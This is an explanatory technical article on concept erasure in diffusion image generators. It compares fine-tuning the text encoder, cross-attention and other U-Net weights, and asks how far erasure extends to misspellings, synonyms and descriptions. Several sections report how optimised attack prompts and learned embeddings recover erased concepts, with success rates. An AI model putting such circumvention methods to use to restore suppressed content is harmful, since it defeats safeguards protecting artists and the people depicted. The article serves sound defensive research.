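# How the fine-tuned component determines whether concept erasure extends to unseen prompts

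## How a prompt reaches the image, and what erasure training sees

Concept erasure changes the weights of a trained text-to-image model so that it no longer draws a chosen concept, such as a living painter's style, a celebrity's face, a cartoon character, nudity, or an everyday object like a church. A developer picks the concept and fine-tunes the model briefly, producing ordinary weights that other people can download and run. One alternative is to filter the output. Stable Diffusion, a widely used open image generator, first came with a filter that blocked unsafe pictures, but anyone with the code could switch it off. Another is to retrain the model on cleaned data, which takes a lot of compute and still does not fully work. *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues, 2023) reports that training Stable Diffusion 2.0 on filtered images took 150,000 GPU-hours.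 On a set of 4,703 test prompts, that model still produced 417 images with exposed body parts, compared with 796 for version 1.4. Fine-tuning version 1.4 with the paper's own method reduced the count to 134.

Erasure training uses only a few prompts, normally built around the concept's name, but users can write anything. In *Ablating Concepts in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Kumari, Shechtman and colleagues (2023) removed Van Gogh's style, but the prompt "starry night painting" still produced his painting. How far an erasure extends to such prompts may depend on which part of the model the developer fine-tuned, since the parts act at different points between the prompt and the image.

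### From words to noise predictions

Suppose someone gives the prompt "a photo of Grumpy Cat" (a real cat, famous online for its scowl) to Stable Diffusion 1.4, a 2022 model used for experiments in much of the erasure literature. A tokeniser first splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, then adds a marker at the front and fills the unused positions at the end with padding. The model then looks up each token's embedding, which is one row of numbers in a table. The embedding for "cat" is the same in "Grumpy Cat", "black cat" and "cat burglar".

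The layers of the text encoder, a network called CLIP, come next. They pass information between positions, so the output vector at "cat" also carries some information about "grumpy". According to CompVis' *Stable Diffusion v1-1 Model Card*, which also covers version 1.4, the encoder's weights stayed fixed while the rest of the model was trained to use its output. The encoder supplies one vector per token position and no summary vector for the whole sentence.

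The picture, meanwhile, starts as random noise. The model works on a compressed version of the image, called a latent, which for a picture of 512 by 512 pixels is a grid of 64 by 64 cells with four numbers in each. At every step the denoiser, a network of the U-Net type, takes the noisy latent and the text vectors and predicts the noise. The sampler removes some of that noise and repeats, typically for a few dozen steps, and a decoder turns the final latent into pixels. The denoiser learned to do this from captioned images by minimising

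$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, c, t) \rVert^2$$

where $z_t$ is the latent at step $t$, $c$ stands for the text vectors, $\epsilon$ is the noise that training added and $\epsilon_\theta$ is the denoiser's prediction of it.

Text gets into the denoiser through one kind of layer only, cross-attention, which Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021), in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, built into the U-Net:

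$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V) = \text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{T}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V, \qquad Q = W_Q\,\varphi(z_t),\quad K = W_K\,c,\quad V = W_V\,c$$

Here $\varphi(z_t)$ stands for the image features at that depth of the network. Each image position produces a query, and each token produces a key and a value. The dot product of a query and a key, divided by the square root of their dimension $d$, measures how well the two match. The softmax turns these scores into weights that add up to one for each image position, and the layer returns the weighted sum of the values. For example, a patch that is turning into a furry face can give a lot of weight to "grumpy" and "cat" and almost none to "photo". A token's key determines its weight at each position, and that weight scales the value the token contributes to the output.

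The text vectors enter cross-attention only through the key and value matrices, $W_K$ and $W_V$. *Multi-Concept Customization of Text-to-Image Diffusion* (Kumari, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) used this fact to teach a model new concepts with little compute. Cross-attention makes up about 5% of the parameters. The rest of the U-Net (self-attention, convolutions, normalisation) works on image features, and the prompt affects it only through features that cross-attention has already altered.

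There is one more step, and it matters for erasure. At each step the sampler runs the denoiser twice, once with the prompt and once with an empty one, and exaggerates the difference:

$$\tilde\epsilon = \epsilon_{\text{empty}} + \alpha\,(\epsilon_{\text{prompt}} - \epsilon_{\text{empty}})$$

This is classifier-free guidance. The first term is the prediction without a prompt, the bracket is what the prompt adds to it, and the guidance scale $\alpha$ is greater than 1; Gandikota and colleagues used 7.5 in their tests. If the denoiser predicts 0.2 for one number in the latent without the prompt and 0.3 with it, the guided prediction is 0.2 + 7.5 × 0.1 = 0.95, so guidance increases the prompt's contribution from 0.1 to 0.75. The model can predict without a prompt because its developers dropped the text from 10% of the examples late in training.

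### Where fine-tuning can act

Researchers have intervened at every stage of this pathway, and the names they give to their interventions are easy to mix up.

| What the developer tunes | What the change can reach |
|---|---|
| Token embeddings | Prompts that contain the tuned token, and no others |
| Text-encoder layers | The text vectors of any prompt, before the denoiser reads them |
| Cross-attention (ESD-x) | How the denoiser reads the text vectors of any prompt |
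| Non-cross-attention weights (ESD-u) | How the denoiser processes image features, whatever the prompt |
| Full denoiser | Both the reading of text and the processing of image features |

The edit in the first row, a new embedding for one token, cannot affect prompts that do not contain that token. The other four edits change weights that every prompt passes through, so they can affect wording that never came up in training, though experiments are needed to show whether they do.

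"Embedding" is the most ambiguous term. Many papers use it for both the lookup-table vectors that enter the text encoder and the vectors that leave it. Kumari and colleagues list three options for fine-tuning. Their "Embedding" option refers to the text embedding inside the text transformer, and their "Full Weights" option covers every parameter of the U-Net but excludes the text encoder. Their cross-attention option updates only the key and value matrices in the cross-attention layers.

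Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD), the method of Gandikota and colleagues, has two versions. ESD-x tunes the cross-attention layers. ESD-u tunes everything else in the U-Net, and the "u" refers to these unconditional layers. Kim and Qi (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, usefully sort methods by the component they modify, but they blur this distinction by describing ESD as tuning either cross-attention or "non-attention modules". ESD-u also tunes the self-attention layers, which are prominent in Gandikota and colleagues' reasons for proposing it.

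### Two training objectives

An erasure method also needs a training target, which defines what the model should predict when given the unwanted prompt. Two targets recur in the literature.

ESD turns guidance upside down. Gandikota and colleagues keep a frozen copy of the original denoiser, whose predictions carry a star below, and train the new one to match this target:

$$\epsilon_\theta(z_t, c, t) \;\leftarrow\; \epsilon^{*}_{\text{empty}} - \eta\,(\epsilon^{*}_{\text{prompt}} - \epsilon^{*}_{\text{empty}})$$

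The right-hand side is the guidance formula with $-\eta$ in place of $\alpha$, so the ESD target moves the prediction away from the concept $c$ instead of towards it, by an amount that $\eta$ controls. Fine-tuning changes the weights so that the model predicts this target. In the example above, with $\eta = 1$, the target is 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1. The user's sampler then applies guidance to the fine-tuned model's predictions. If the prediction for the empty prompt has stayed at 0.2, the result is 0.2 + 7.5 × (0.1 − 0.2) = −0.55, where the original model gave 0.95, so guidance now moves the image away from the concept.

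Training consists of 1,000 updates. In each one, the model being trained produces a partly denoised latent from the prompt $c$, the frozen copy predicts the noise in that latent with and without $c$, and the update moves the trained model's prediction towards a target that combines those two predictions. The process needs no training images. Larger values of $\eta$ erase more of the concept but also do more damage to images of unrelated objects. When the concept was "nudity", $\eta = 1$ removed 83% of nudity cases and lowered classification accuracy on images of unrelated objects by 7%, while $\eta = 10$ removed 92% and lowered accuracy by 34%.

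Gandikota and colleagues derive the training target by taking the original model's distribution over images and dividing the probability of each image $x$ by $P(c \mid x)^{\eta}$, where $P(c \mid x)$ measures how strongly the image suggests the concept. This adjustment doesn't depend on the wording of a prompt, so a picture of a church would become less likely however the user had asked for it. But the loss constrains the model's prediction under only one prompt, $c$. Any effect on a differently worded request for a church depends on the weights that the two requests share.

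Kumari and colleagues give the model somewhere to go. They pair the unwanted target with a broader anchor concept, such as "cat" for "Grumpy Cat" or generic paintings for Van Gogh, and train the model to treat the first as though it were the second:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\,w_t\,\lVert \text{sg}[\epsilon_\theta(z_t, c_{\text{anchor}}, t)] - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, c_{\text{target}}, t) \rVert\,\right]$$

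The factor $w_t$ weights the steps, and "sg" (stop-gradient) holds the anchor prediction fixed, so that "Grumpy Cat" moves towards "cat" and not the reverse. The objective comes from minimising the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions, which for diffusion models reduces to the distance between two noise predictions. The latents here are noised pictures of ordinary cats, whereas ESD's come from the unwanted prompt. Because the phrase "Grumpy Cat" contains the word "cat", training could damage the anchor too, so Kumari and colleagues add the normal training loss on anchor prompts and their images.

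Some methods that edit cross-attention, such as Unified Concept Editing (UCE), also use an anchor, but instead of taking gradient steps, they solve directly for key and value matrices that map the target's text vectors to the anchor's outputs.

Both objectives train on a narrow range of prompts. ESD uses a single expression, either the artist's name, the object's class name, or the word "nudity". Kumari and colleagues use more varied prompts. To erase an instance such as Grumpy Cat, they asked ChatGPT for 200 captions containing the word "cat", generated 1,000 images from them, and swapped "Grumpy Cat" into the captions. To erase a style, they collected 200 painting prompts and added "in the style of Van Gogh" or a similar phrase. Training converged more slowly with only 10 or 50 prompts. Every target prompt still contains the concept's name, except when they erase memorised images. In that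 case the target is a near-copy of one training picture, and they added three paraphrases of its caption that also tended to produce the copy.

*A Concept is More Than a Word* (Pham, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) calls a single keyword a "narrow point estimate" of a concept and criticizes most existing methods for relying on one. The criticism fits ESD's training set. It fits the training set of Kumari and colleagues less well, since their 200 captions at least vary the words around the concept's name.

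### Wording that training leaves out

An unseen prompt here is one that was absent from erasure training and makes the original model draw the concept. There are four main kinds, which diverge from the training prompts at different points along the pathway.

The tokeniser usually splits a misspelling such as "Van Gough" into different tokens from those of the correct name, so the first lookup returns different embeddings. The encoder may still produce text vectors close to those for the correct name, particularly if the misspelling is common in CLIP's training captions.

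A synonym, such as "kitten" for an erased "cat", uses a different token, but one the encoder has already learned. The same applies to nicknames and aliases.

Descriptive prompts describe a concept without using its name or a synonym. Pham and colleagues give "the first Black U.S. president" for Barack Obama and "a yellow fruit that monkeys love" for a banana. No single token in either prompt stands for the concept, so if the model draws Obama or a banana, it has assembled the concept from several words somewhere in the encoder or the denoiser. An edit that acts only on the name's token doesn't apply here, because the prompt doesn't contain that token.

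A composition keeps the concept but changes the words around it, as in "Henry Cavill in a red suit" after training on "a photo of Henry Cavill". The token embeddings for the name are the same as in training, but the text vectors may differ because the encoder mixes in the surrounding words. The denoiser also has other things to draw at the same time. Kumari and colleagues' varied captions include some such compositions, so a prompt can be new for an ESD model but not for one of theirs.

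All four are ordinary wording that a person might type by accident, out of habit, or with a little ingenuity. Kim and Qi separately survey prompts that an attacker optimises. Such an attack searches over tokens or vectors, sometimes with access to the model's internals, until the erased concept reappears, and the resulting string may be meaningless to a reader. The attack tests whether any input can recover the concept, whereas ordinary wording tests whether the erasure extends to the meaning of the name.

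### Measuring how far an erasure carries

The percentage of images in which the concept fails to appear is a poor measure of erasure on unseen prompts, because the original model may never have drawn the concept from those prompts. In an extreme case from the EMMA benchmark (Wei, Nakashima and Garcia, 2025), Stable Diffusion 1.4 with no erasure scores 96.0 out of 100 for "erasing" celebrities on short descriptions.

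The same thing can happen with plain names. Gandikota and colleagues erased ten object classes with ESD-u, one class per model, and ran an image classifier over 500 pictures for each class. The original model drew a recognisable cassette player in only 15.6% of its pictures, while the model trained to erase churches still drew a church in 54.2%. On the raw score, which is the share of pictures without the object, the original model had erased cassette players (84.4%) far better than the trained model had erased churches (45.8%).

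The remedy is to divide by what the original model could do:

$$\text{share of the original rate} = \frac{\text{rate at which the erased model draws the concept}}{\text{rate at which the original model draws it}}$$

with the same prompts above and below the line. A share of 0% means complete erasure on those prompts, and 100% means no effect. For churches the share is 54.2 / 73.8, or 73%. For cassette players it is 0.6 / 15.6, about 4%.

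The raw score can be badly misleading when comparing two kinds of prompt. Suppose the original model draws Grumpy Cat in 90 of 100 images when the prompt contains the name, and in 10 of 100 when the prompt only describes a scowling, flat-faced cat. After erasure, the counts are 18 and 8. The raw scores are 82% for the name and 92% for the description, which suggests that erasure works better on descriptions. But the shares are 20% (18 of 90) for the name and 80% (8 of 10) for the description, so erasure has removed most of the name's effect and very little of the description's.

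Ren, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Six-CD*, report the removed fraction, which is one minus the share. They define a prompt's effectiveness as the fraction of random seeds for which the original model produces the unwanted content, and they find that most prompts in I2P, a popular set of prompts for testing unsafe content, have low effectiveness. If a prompt works on one seed in five, about 80% of its images are harmless before any erasure. They therefore assembled subsets of prompts that succeed on at least four seeds in five. Across nine removal methods, results on these subsets correlated closely with results on the full sets (0.977 for harmful content and 0.984 for nudity). This gives some reassurance that the ratio remains reliable when prompts vary in strength, though all of these prompts concern broad categories of content and none describes one particular cat.

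The ratio is unreliable when the original model rarely draws the concept, because a few images can change it substantially. If the original model draws the concept in 5 of 100 images, then 4 appearances in 100 after erasure give a ratio of 80%, and 6 give 120%.

A low share can also come from a model that has become worse at generating images in general. In the ESD-u experiment, the average rate for the erased class fell from 78.2% to 12.6%, a share of 16%. The average for the nine classes not targeted for erasure also fell, from 78.2% to 63.2%, a share of 81%. When an edit lowers the share on unseen prompts, the rate for unrelated concepts must therefore also be checked, because some of the drop may come from general damage to the model.

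## The case for editing the text encoder

Researchers who edit the text encoder build their case on its position: the denoiser has no other access to the words. Farashah, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *TEA*, express it by writing a text-to-image model $M$ as two functions in sequence:

$$M = G \circ \tau$$

Here $\tau$ is the text encoder and $G$ is everything after it. This approach fine-tunes $\tau$ and keeps $G$ frozen. $G$ receives the prompt only as text vectors, so two prompts with the same vectors give the same picture from the same starting noise. If fine-tuning gives "a portrait of Grumpy Cat" the vectors of "a portrait of a cat", the model draws an ordinary cat, even though the denoiser could still draw Grumpy Cat. The encoder should also produce similar vectors for wordings that mean the same thing. If it does, one edit to the encoder can change the output for all of them.

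The claim about the frozen denoiser follows from the architecture, but whether the one about similar wordings holds depends on what the encoder has learned and which part of it the developer changes.

### One embedding or every layer

Write a prompt $p$ as a sequence of tokens $w_1, \dots, w_T$. Let $E(w)$ be the lookup-table embedding of token $w$, and $F_\theta$ the encoder layers with weights $\theta$. The text vectors are then

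$$c(p) = F_\theta\big(E(w_1), \dots, E(w_T)\big)$$

An edit to the embedding of one token $k$ leaves all the other inputs to $F_\theta$ as they were, which is why it cannot affect a prompt without that token:

$$k \notin p \;\Rightarrow\; c'(p) = c(p)$$

The edit affects every prompt that contains the token, including prompts it was not meant to change. A new embedding for "grumpy" would also alter the output for "a grumpy old man".

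Changing the layer weights from $\theta$ to $\theta + \Delta$ can affect any prompt, including the empty one that guidance uses. For a small change,

$$c'(p) - c(p) \approx J(p)\,\Delta$$

where $J(p)$ holds the derivatives of the text vectors with respect to the weights. If $\Delta$ comes from one gradient step of size $\lambda$ on a training prompt $q$, this becomes

$$c'(p) - c(p) \approx -\lambda\, J(p)\,J(q)^{T} g$$

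where $g$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the text vectors of $q$. So a step computed on "Grumpy Cat" moves the vectors of a description only to the extent that the two prompts depend on the weights in similar ways. If the product $J(p)J(q)^T$ is close to zero, the description keeps its old vectors and the frozen denoiser draws the same cat as before.

Edits to cross-attention face the same limit. The text encoder may have an advantage if it already represents paraphrases similarly. CLIP's encoder gives some reason to expect this, because it was trained to match captions with images. But as Arad, Orgad and Belinkov (2023) explain in *ReFACT*, that training compares the image with a single text vector, the one at the end-of-text token. Stable Diffusion's denoiser uses the vectors at every position, and CLIP's training puts less direct pressure on the other vectors to be similar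 across paraphrases.

### Finding a concept inside the encoder

Early support for editing the encoder came from experiments on where a model stores knowledge. In *Localizing and Editing Knowledge in Text-to-Image Generative Models*, Basu, Zhao and colleagues (2023) added noise to the embedding of a prompt's subject, such as "Van Gogh", so that the image no longer matched the prompt. They then copied in one layer's activations from a run with the original embedding and checked whether the right image returned. In Stable Diffusion's CLIP encoder, only the first self-attention layer, at the subject's last token, restored the image. In the U-Net, the locations that mattered were spread over many layers. Basu, Zhao and colleagues used this result to build Diff-QuickFix, which edits one matrix in that encoder layer by solving for it directly, in under a second.

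This is a fairly narrow basis for expecting erasure to generalise. The experiment disturbs and restores the position of a name, and a descriptive prompt has no such position. The result also varies between models. Basu, Rezaei and colleagues (2024), in *On Mechanistic Knowledge Localization in Text-to-Image Generative Models*, found no single location in the encoders of two later models, SD-XL and DeepFloyd, and concluded that one appears only when a model uses a CLIP encoder by itself. The denoiser also has a few places that control a concept. In Stable Diffusion 1.5, they removed a style by feeding a different prompt's vectors to just two neighbouring cross-attention layers.

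An early method that fine-tuned the text encoder cast further doubt on the first layer. In *Erasing Concepts from Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Few-shot Unlearning*, Fuchi and Takagi (2024) reversed the sign of Stable Diffusion's training loss. Using four real pictures of the unwanted concept, with simple captions naming it, they adjusted the encoder to make the frozen U-Net worse at predicting the noise in those pictures. They stopped after four or five passes over the pictures, which took seven or eight seconds, because maximising the error completely would have ruined the encoder. Although they specified no anchor, the Eiffel Tower turned into other towers and Snoopy into a dog.

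Fuchi and Takagi updated all the encoder's feed-forward layers and its last self-attention layer. When they updated only the first self-attention layer, Snoopy still appeared. When they updated only the feed-forward layers, he disappeared by the fifth pass. So the layer that restores a concept in a tracing experiment need not be the layer where a few small gradient steps can erase it. The full method failed to erase "church" and "parachute". Fuchi and Takagi suggest that "church" covers too large a region of the encoder's space for a slight change to move it elsewhere. Churches also remained in more than half of the pictures after ESD-u, so some concepts may be hard to erase from either component. Fuchi and Takagi showed that encoder edits can be fast, but they used test prompts that named the concept and judged the results mostly by eye, so their results don't establish how well the erasure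 extends to other prompts.

### Updating the first block with a loss at the last

Lee, Kim and Hwang (2026), in *Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via High-Level Representation Misdirection*, returned to the first layer to ask why editing it does so much damage. Diff-QuickFix works well on artistic styles and objects. On a benchmark where every test prompt names a style, it removed the target style from 96.4% of images and kept 93.9% of the other styles recognisable. It did less well on nudity. On 931 prompts from I2P, it reduced the share of images flagged for nudity from 24.8% to 7.1%, but the CLIP score, which measures how well an image matches its caption, fell from 0.310 to 0.273 on ordinary captions.

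A later, more forceful variant trained the first block to move its own output for nudity prompts towards random directions. The share of flagged images fell to 0.75%, but largely because the model had stopped following prompts, as shown by a sharp drop in its CLIP score to 0.187.

Their explanation relies on *Diffusion Lens* (2024), which introduced a method for inspecting the encoder's intermediate layers. The method applies the encoder's final normalisation to a layer's output vectors, then uses the denoiser to generate an image from them. Lee and colleagues interpret the results as showing that early layers hold a "bag of concepts", a loose collection of parts that later layers combine into a meaning. Many prompts use the same parts. A loss on the first block's output penalises the parts themselves, so pushing away the parts of a nude figure also distorts parts the model needs for a clothed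 figure or a beach.

Their method, HiRM, still updates only the first block but places the loss at the last one:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta_1) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \lVert h_t^{(L)} - s\,\hat r_t \rVert^2$$

Here $\theta_1$ is the first block's weights, $h_t^{(L)}$ is the vector for token $t$ at the last block, $\hat r_t$ is a random direction and $s$ sets the strength of the push. A second version replaces the random direction with the vectors of a broader concept, such as "painting" for "Van Gogh". The gradient passes back from the last block through frozen layers, so the loss depends on the combined meaning of the parts. The first block can leave its parts roughly unchanged, as long as the target's final meaning changes.

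An ablation by Lee and colleagues supports this account. They updated the same first block in every run and changed only where they measured the loss. With the loss at the attention output of the last block, 2.5% of images were flagged and the CLIP score stayed at 0.301, against 0.187 for the forceful variant. Depth was not the only factor, since 13.1% of images were still flagged when they used the feed-forward output of that same last block. Because every run tuned the same weights, these differences come from the training target rather than the component.

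HiRM trains on very little text. It uses only the artist's name to erase Van Gogh, and one prompt listing nine related terms to erase nudity. It also reduces nudity on I2P, a set of prompts written by real users, which is some evidence that the erasure extends beyond those terms. Lee and colleagues leave more intricate concepts, including compositional prompts, to future work, and note that pushing every token equally may suppress information unrelated to the target.

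### TEA and its bound

Farashah and colleagues trained on more varied text and tried to identify what would make an encoder edit work for every wording of a concept. For nudity, they had a language model write 50 prompts containing the concept and five anchor prompts for each, making 250 pairs. The anchors keep the scene but drop the concept. For example, "topless woman in garden" is paired with "woman in floral summer dress in garden". They used 20 prompts to erase an artist's style and 10 to erase a celebrity, again with five anchors each.

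TEA trains two networks against each other. The discriminator, a small two-layer network, receives one token's vector at a time from the end of the encoder and estimates the probability $D$ that it came from a concept prompt. The encoder then changes so that concept prompts look like anchors to the discriminator. Its loss is

$$\lambda_{\text{adv}}\,\big\langle -\log(1 - D(h^{c}_t)) \big\rangle \;+\; \lambda_{\text{pres}}\,\big\langle 1 - \cos(h^{a}_t,\, h^{a,\text{orig}}_t) \big\rangle$$

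where $h^c_t$ and $h^a_t$ are token vectors from concept and anchor prompts, and the angle brackets are averages over tokens, leaving out padding. The first term falls as the discriminator mistakes concept tokens for anchor tokens. The second is a preservation loss, which keeps each anchor's vectors pointing in the same direction as in the original encoder. The two networks take turns to update, and training takes about five seconds.

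TEA uses its anchors only as examples of safe text for the discriminator, and never pulls a concept prompt towards its paired anchor. Kumari and colleagues, by contrast, trained the prediction for "Grumpy Cat" to match the one for "cat". When Farashah and colleagues replaced TEA's clothed anchors with prompts that just left out the concept word, erasure weakened only slightly.

The theory behind the method starts from concept risk, the probability that the model draws the concept from a prompt picked at random from some distribution. Let $h(z)$ be the probability that the frozen denoiser draws the concept given text vectors $z$. Let $D_c$ and $D_{\neg c}$ be the distributions of text vectors that the edited encoder produces for concept prompts and concept-free prompts, respectively. The risks $R_c$ and $R_{\neg c}$ are the averages of $h$ over these distributions.

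The H-divergence measures how well a classifier from some set $\mathcal{H}$ could tell the two distributions apart:

$$d_{\mathcal{H}}(D_{\neg c}, D_c) = 2 \sup_{\eta \in \mathcal{H}} \big|\Pr_{D_{\neg c}}[\eta = 1] - \Pr_{D_c}[\eta = 1]\big|$$

It is 0 if no classifier in the set does better than chance and 2 if one separates them perfectly. The bound is

$$R_c \;\le\; R_{\neg c} + \tfrac{1}{2}\, d_{\mathcal{H}}(D_{\neg c}, D_c)$$

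The proof uses the fact that the average of a quantity between 0 and 1 equals the integral, over $t$ from 0 to 1, of the probability that the quantity exceeds $t$. If $\mathcal{H}$ contains the test "is $h(z)$ greater than $t$?" for every threshold $t$, then the two probabilities differ by at most half the divergence at each $t$, and the same bound holds for their integrals.

Suppose the best classifier flags 60% of concept prompts and 10% of concept-free ones. The divergence is 2 × (0.6 − 0.1) = 1. If the model draws the concept from 2% of concept-free prompts, the bound guarantees that it does so from at most 52% of concept prompts. To lower that guarantee to 5%, the rates at which the classifier flags the two kinds of prompt would have to be within three percentage points of each other.

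### From 50 prompts to every wording

The bound is correct and applies equally to misspellings, synonyms, descriptions and compositions, as long as they belong to the distribution of concept prompts. But TEA trains on 50 samples from that distribution. Farashah and colleagues print ten of them, and each contains "nude", "topless" or "without clothes". Matching the vectors of such prompts to those of the anchors makes the divergence small on the sample, but it could still be large on descriptions that use none of these words.

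Because the risk is an average over the whole distribution, it can be low even if erasure fails on a rare type of prompt. If descriptions made up 3% of concept prompts and all of them still produced the concept, they would add only three percentage points to the risk.

The theorem also needs a set of classifiers rich enough to include tests on $h$, which depends on how the denoiser responds to a whole sequence of vectors. TEA's discriminator classifies only one vector at a time, so it could fail on every individual token while a combination of tokens still made the denoiser draw the concept.

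Farashah and colleagues checked how far concept prompts and anchor prompts had merged by testing how well a linear classifier could tell them apart at each layer. They averaged the token vectors in each prompt, trained the classifier on those averages, and converted its test error $\varepsilon$ into a score, $2(1 - 2\varepsilon)$, which is 0 when the classifier performs at chance (50% error) and 2 when it makes no errors. In the original encoder, the classifier could separate the two groups at every layer. TEA lowered the score at every transformer layer, most in the last ones. DES, another method that fine-tunes the encoder, lowered it less.

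As a control, they ran the same test on concept prompts and ordinary image captions about other things. The score stayed close to 2, so TEA had not simply made all text look alike. The result is good evidence that the training does what its designers intended. But linear classifiers on averaged vectors are a much weaker set than the theorem requires, so a low score doesn't establish a low divergence. The analysis also used random splits, which test the classifier on prompts it wasn't trained on but don't test the encoder on kinds of wording it wasn't trained on.

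In another experiment, which bears more directly on the difference between tokens and layers, Farashah and colleagues applied the adversarial loss only at the words that carried the concept in each training prompt. The success rate of MMA, a set of prompts optimised to get around safety measures, rose from 1.2% with the full method to 28.3%. They attribute this to self-attention. In "a nude woman in a forest", the vectors at "woman" and "forest" also carry information about "nude", so the denoiser can recover the concept from positions that the restricted training left alone. CLIP passes information only from earlier words to later ones, so this affects only the words after "nude".

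TEA's erasure extends somewhat beyond its training prompts. On the full set of I2P prompts, a detector found over 99% fewer exposed body parts in its images than in the original model's. Male nudity fell about as much as female nudity, although the training prompts mostly described women.

### The same objective in two places

None of these results isolates the effect of the fine-tuned component, because the methods also differ in their objectives and prompts. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Defensive Unlearning with Adversarial Training for Robust Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, came closer by applying the ESD objective for nudity to the U-Net in one model and to the text encoder in another. Attacks with optimised prompts succeeded 73.2% of the time against the model with the edited U-Net and 3.5% of the time against the model with the edited text encoder.

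Much of that difference may come from damage to the encoder, since an encoder that garbles every prompt will also resist attacks. Zhang and colleagues also measured FID, a distance between the statistics of generated and real images, where lower is better. The original model scored 16.7, the model with the edited U-Net 18.2, and the model with the edited encoder 59.1.

The paper's own method, AdvUnlearn, allows a fairer comparison because image quality was about equal whether it was applied to the U-Net or the text encoder (FID 19.9 and 19.3). AdvUnlearn trains against attack prompts and adds a penalty for changing the model's predictions on 243 harmless prompts. Attacks succeeded 64.8% of the time when it was applied to the U-Net, compared with 21.1% when it was applied to the encoder. Training only the encoder's first layer was enough for styles and objects, but nudity required training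 many more layers.

The frozen denoiser, however, can still draw the concept if any input produces the vectors that the encoder originally gave for it. Zhang and colleagues tested this with an attack that learns a new embedding, which no user could type, from pictures and inserts it into the prompt. After they erased Van Gogh's style from the encoder, this attack recovered it in 28% of cases, compared with 2% for an attack restricted to real tokens.

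Across different methods, the component predicts much less. Farashah and colleagues ran three sets of adversarial nudity prompts on Stable Diffusion 1.4, with these average results:

| Method | What it changes | Attack success | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| TEA | Text encoder | 1.1% | 14.0 |
| DES | Text encoder | 1.2% | 14.1 |
| AdvUnlearn | Text encoder | 1.4% | 14.4 |
| Safe-CLIP | Text encoder | 56.0% | 10.3 |
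| GLoCE | Modules added to the denoiser | 3.1% | 14.0 |
| SalUn | Selected U-Net weights | 4.0% | 36.4 |
| ESD | U-Net | 32.6% | 12.0 |
| UCE | Cross-attention | 43.4% | 11.8 |

The three best methods all edit the text encoder, and Farashah and colleagues conclude that encoder edits are more robust. But Safe-CLIP also edits the encoder and does worse than every denoiser method in the table. GLoCE edits the denoiser and comes within two percentage points of TEA at the same FID.

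All of these are attacks. The closest comparison on ordinary wording comes from Arad and colleagues, who updated facts in a model instead of erasing concepts. Their method, ReFACT, changes one feed-forward matrix in the encoder so that "the Prince of Wales" means Prince William instead of Prince Charles, which is similar to mapping a target onto an anchor. They compared it with TIME, which edits the key and value matrices in cross-attention, on related prompts that the edit had not used. Most of the examples they show keep the edited phrase and change the setting, as in "the Prince of Wales in the park", but some are paraphrases, such as "heir apparent to the British throne".

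On TIME's own dataset, the edit took effect in 88.0% of images from related prompts with ReFACT and 64.1% with TIME. On a new dataset of roles and appearances, the figures were 86.8% and 42.7%, though Arad and colleagues had to adapt TIME, which expects the old and new phrases to share words. Part of the gap arises because TIME's edits often failed even on the prompts they were made for. Dividing each method's success rate on related prompts by its success rate on the edited prompt gives 90% for ReFACT and 77% for TIME on the first dataset, and 93% and 82% on the second. By this measure, ReFACT's encoder edits still generalize better, but by 11 to 13 percentage points instead of 24 to 44.

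ReFACT's edits also extended to synonyms, so an edit to "a cat" changed pictures of "a kitten" too. But when Arad and colleagues edited one feature of a celebrity, such as by adding glasses, ReFACT sometimes changed the whole face. TIME, which edits cross-attention, preserved the face better.

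## The case for editing the rest of the denoiser

Editing the text encoder or cross-attention changes what the prompt's words contribute to the image. In 2023, Gandikota and colleagues proposed ESD-u for concepts that people can request in many ways. It fine-tunes the weights that process image features and leaves cross-attention unchanged. If those weights help to build a church whenever one starts to appear, changing them should remove churches no matter what words the user typed.

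Two similar pictures of a car, which Stable Diffusion generated from different prompts, illustrate the difference between cross-attention and self-attention. Heat maps from one block of the U-Net showed that cross-attention's contribution to the car depended on whether the prompt contained the word "car", whereas self-attention contributed to the car's features either way.

This is a single example, and a layer can contribute to a car without being essential to it. In tracing experiments by Basu, Zhao and colleagues, restoring the U-Net's first self-attention layer brought back a style, but not an object, an action or a colour, while a cross-attention layer in the middle of the network mattered for actions. Self-attention therefore carries some visual knowledge, but so does cross-attention, and the layers that matter vary with the kind of concept and with the model. In SD-XL, Basu, Rezaei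 and colleagues found that only about 5% of the U-Net's layers mattered in this way, far fewer than in earlier versions of Stable Diffusion.

### From one name to other wordings

When ESD-u trains on the prompt "church", each update uses a partly denoised picture, so the latent often contains a half-formed church, with a roofline and perhaps a steeple. The training target points away from the church. The key and value matrices that process the word "church" stay fixed, so ESD-u has to reach this target by changing how the denoiser continues a picture that already looks somewhat like a church.

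Now suppose a user asks for "a stone building with a steeple where Christians worship". The text encoder and cross-attention still work as before and begin to steer the noise towards the same shapes. Once a roofline and steeple appear, the latent resembles those from training, and the updated weights respond as they learned to.

A single linear layer shows why the component might matter. Suppose the layer multiplies its input $x$ by a matrix $W$, and $g$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's output. A gradient step of size $\lambda$ changes $W$ by $-\lambda\, g\, x^{T}$. For a different input $x'$, the output then changes by

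$$\Delta W\, x' = -\lambda\,(x^{T}x')\,g$$

The size of the change depends on $x^{T}x'$, the overlap between the two inputs. These inputs are text vectors for the key and value matrices of cross-attention, and image features for a convolution or self-attention layer. Suppose all the inputs have length 1, and the name and the description have an overlap of 0.3 in their text vectors but 0.9 in the image features they lead to. An update to a key or value matrix would then have 30% of its trained effect on the description, while an update to a convolution would have 90%.

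However, cross-attention has already altered the image features, so features formed under the prompt "church" contain some trace of that word. ESD-u could learn to respond to this trace instead of the steeple. The loss doesn't distinguish between the two, because every half-formed church in training comes with the word "church".

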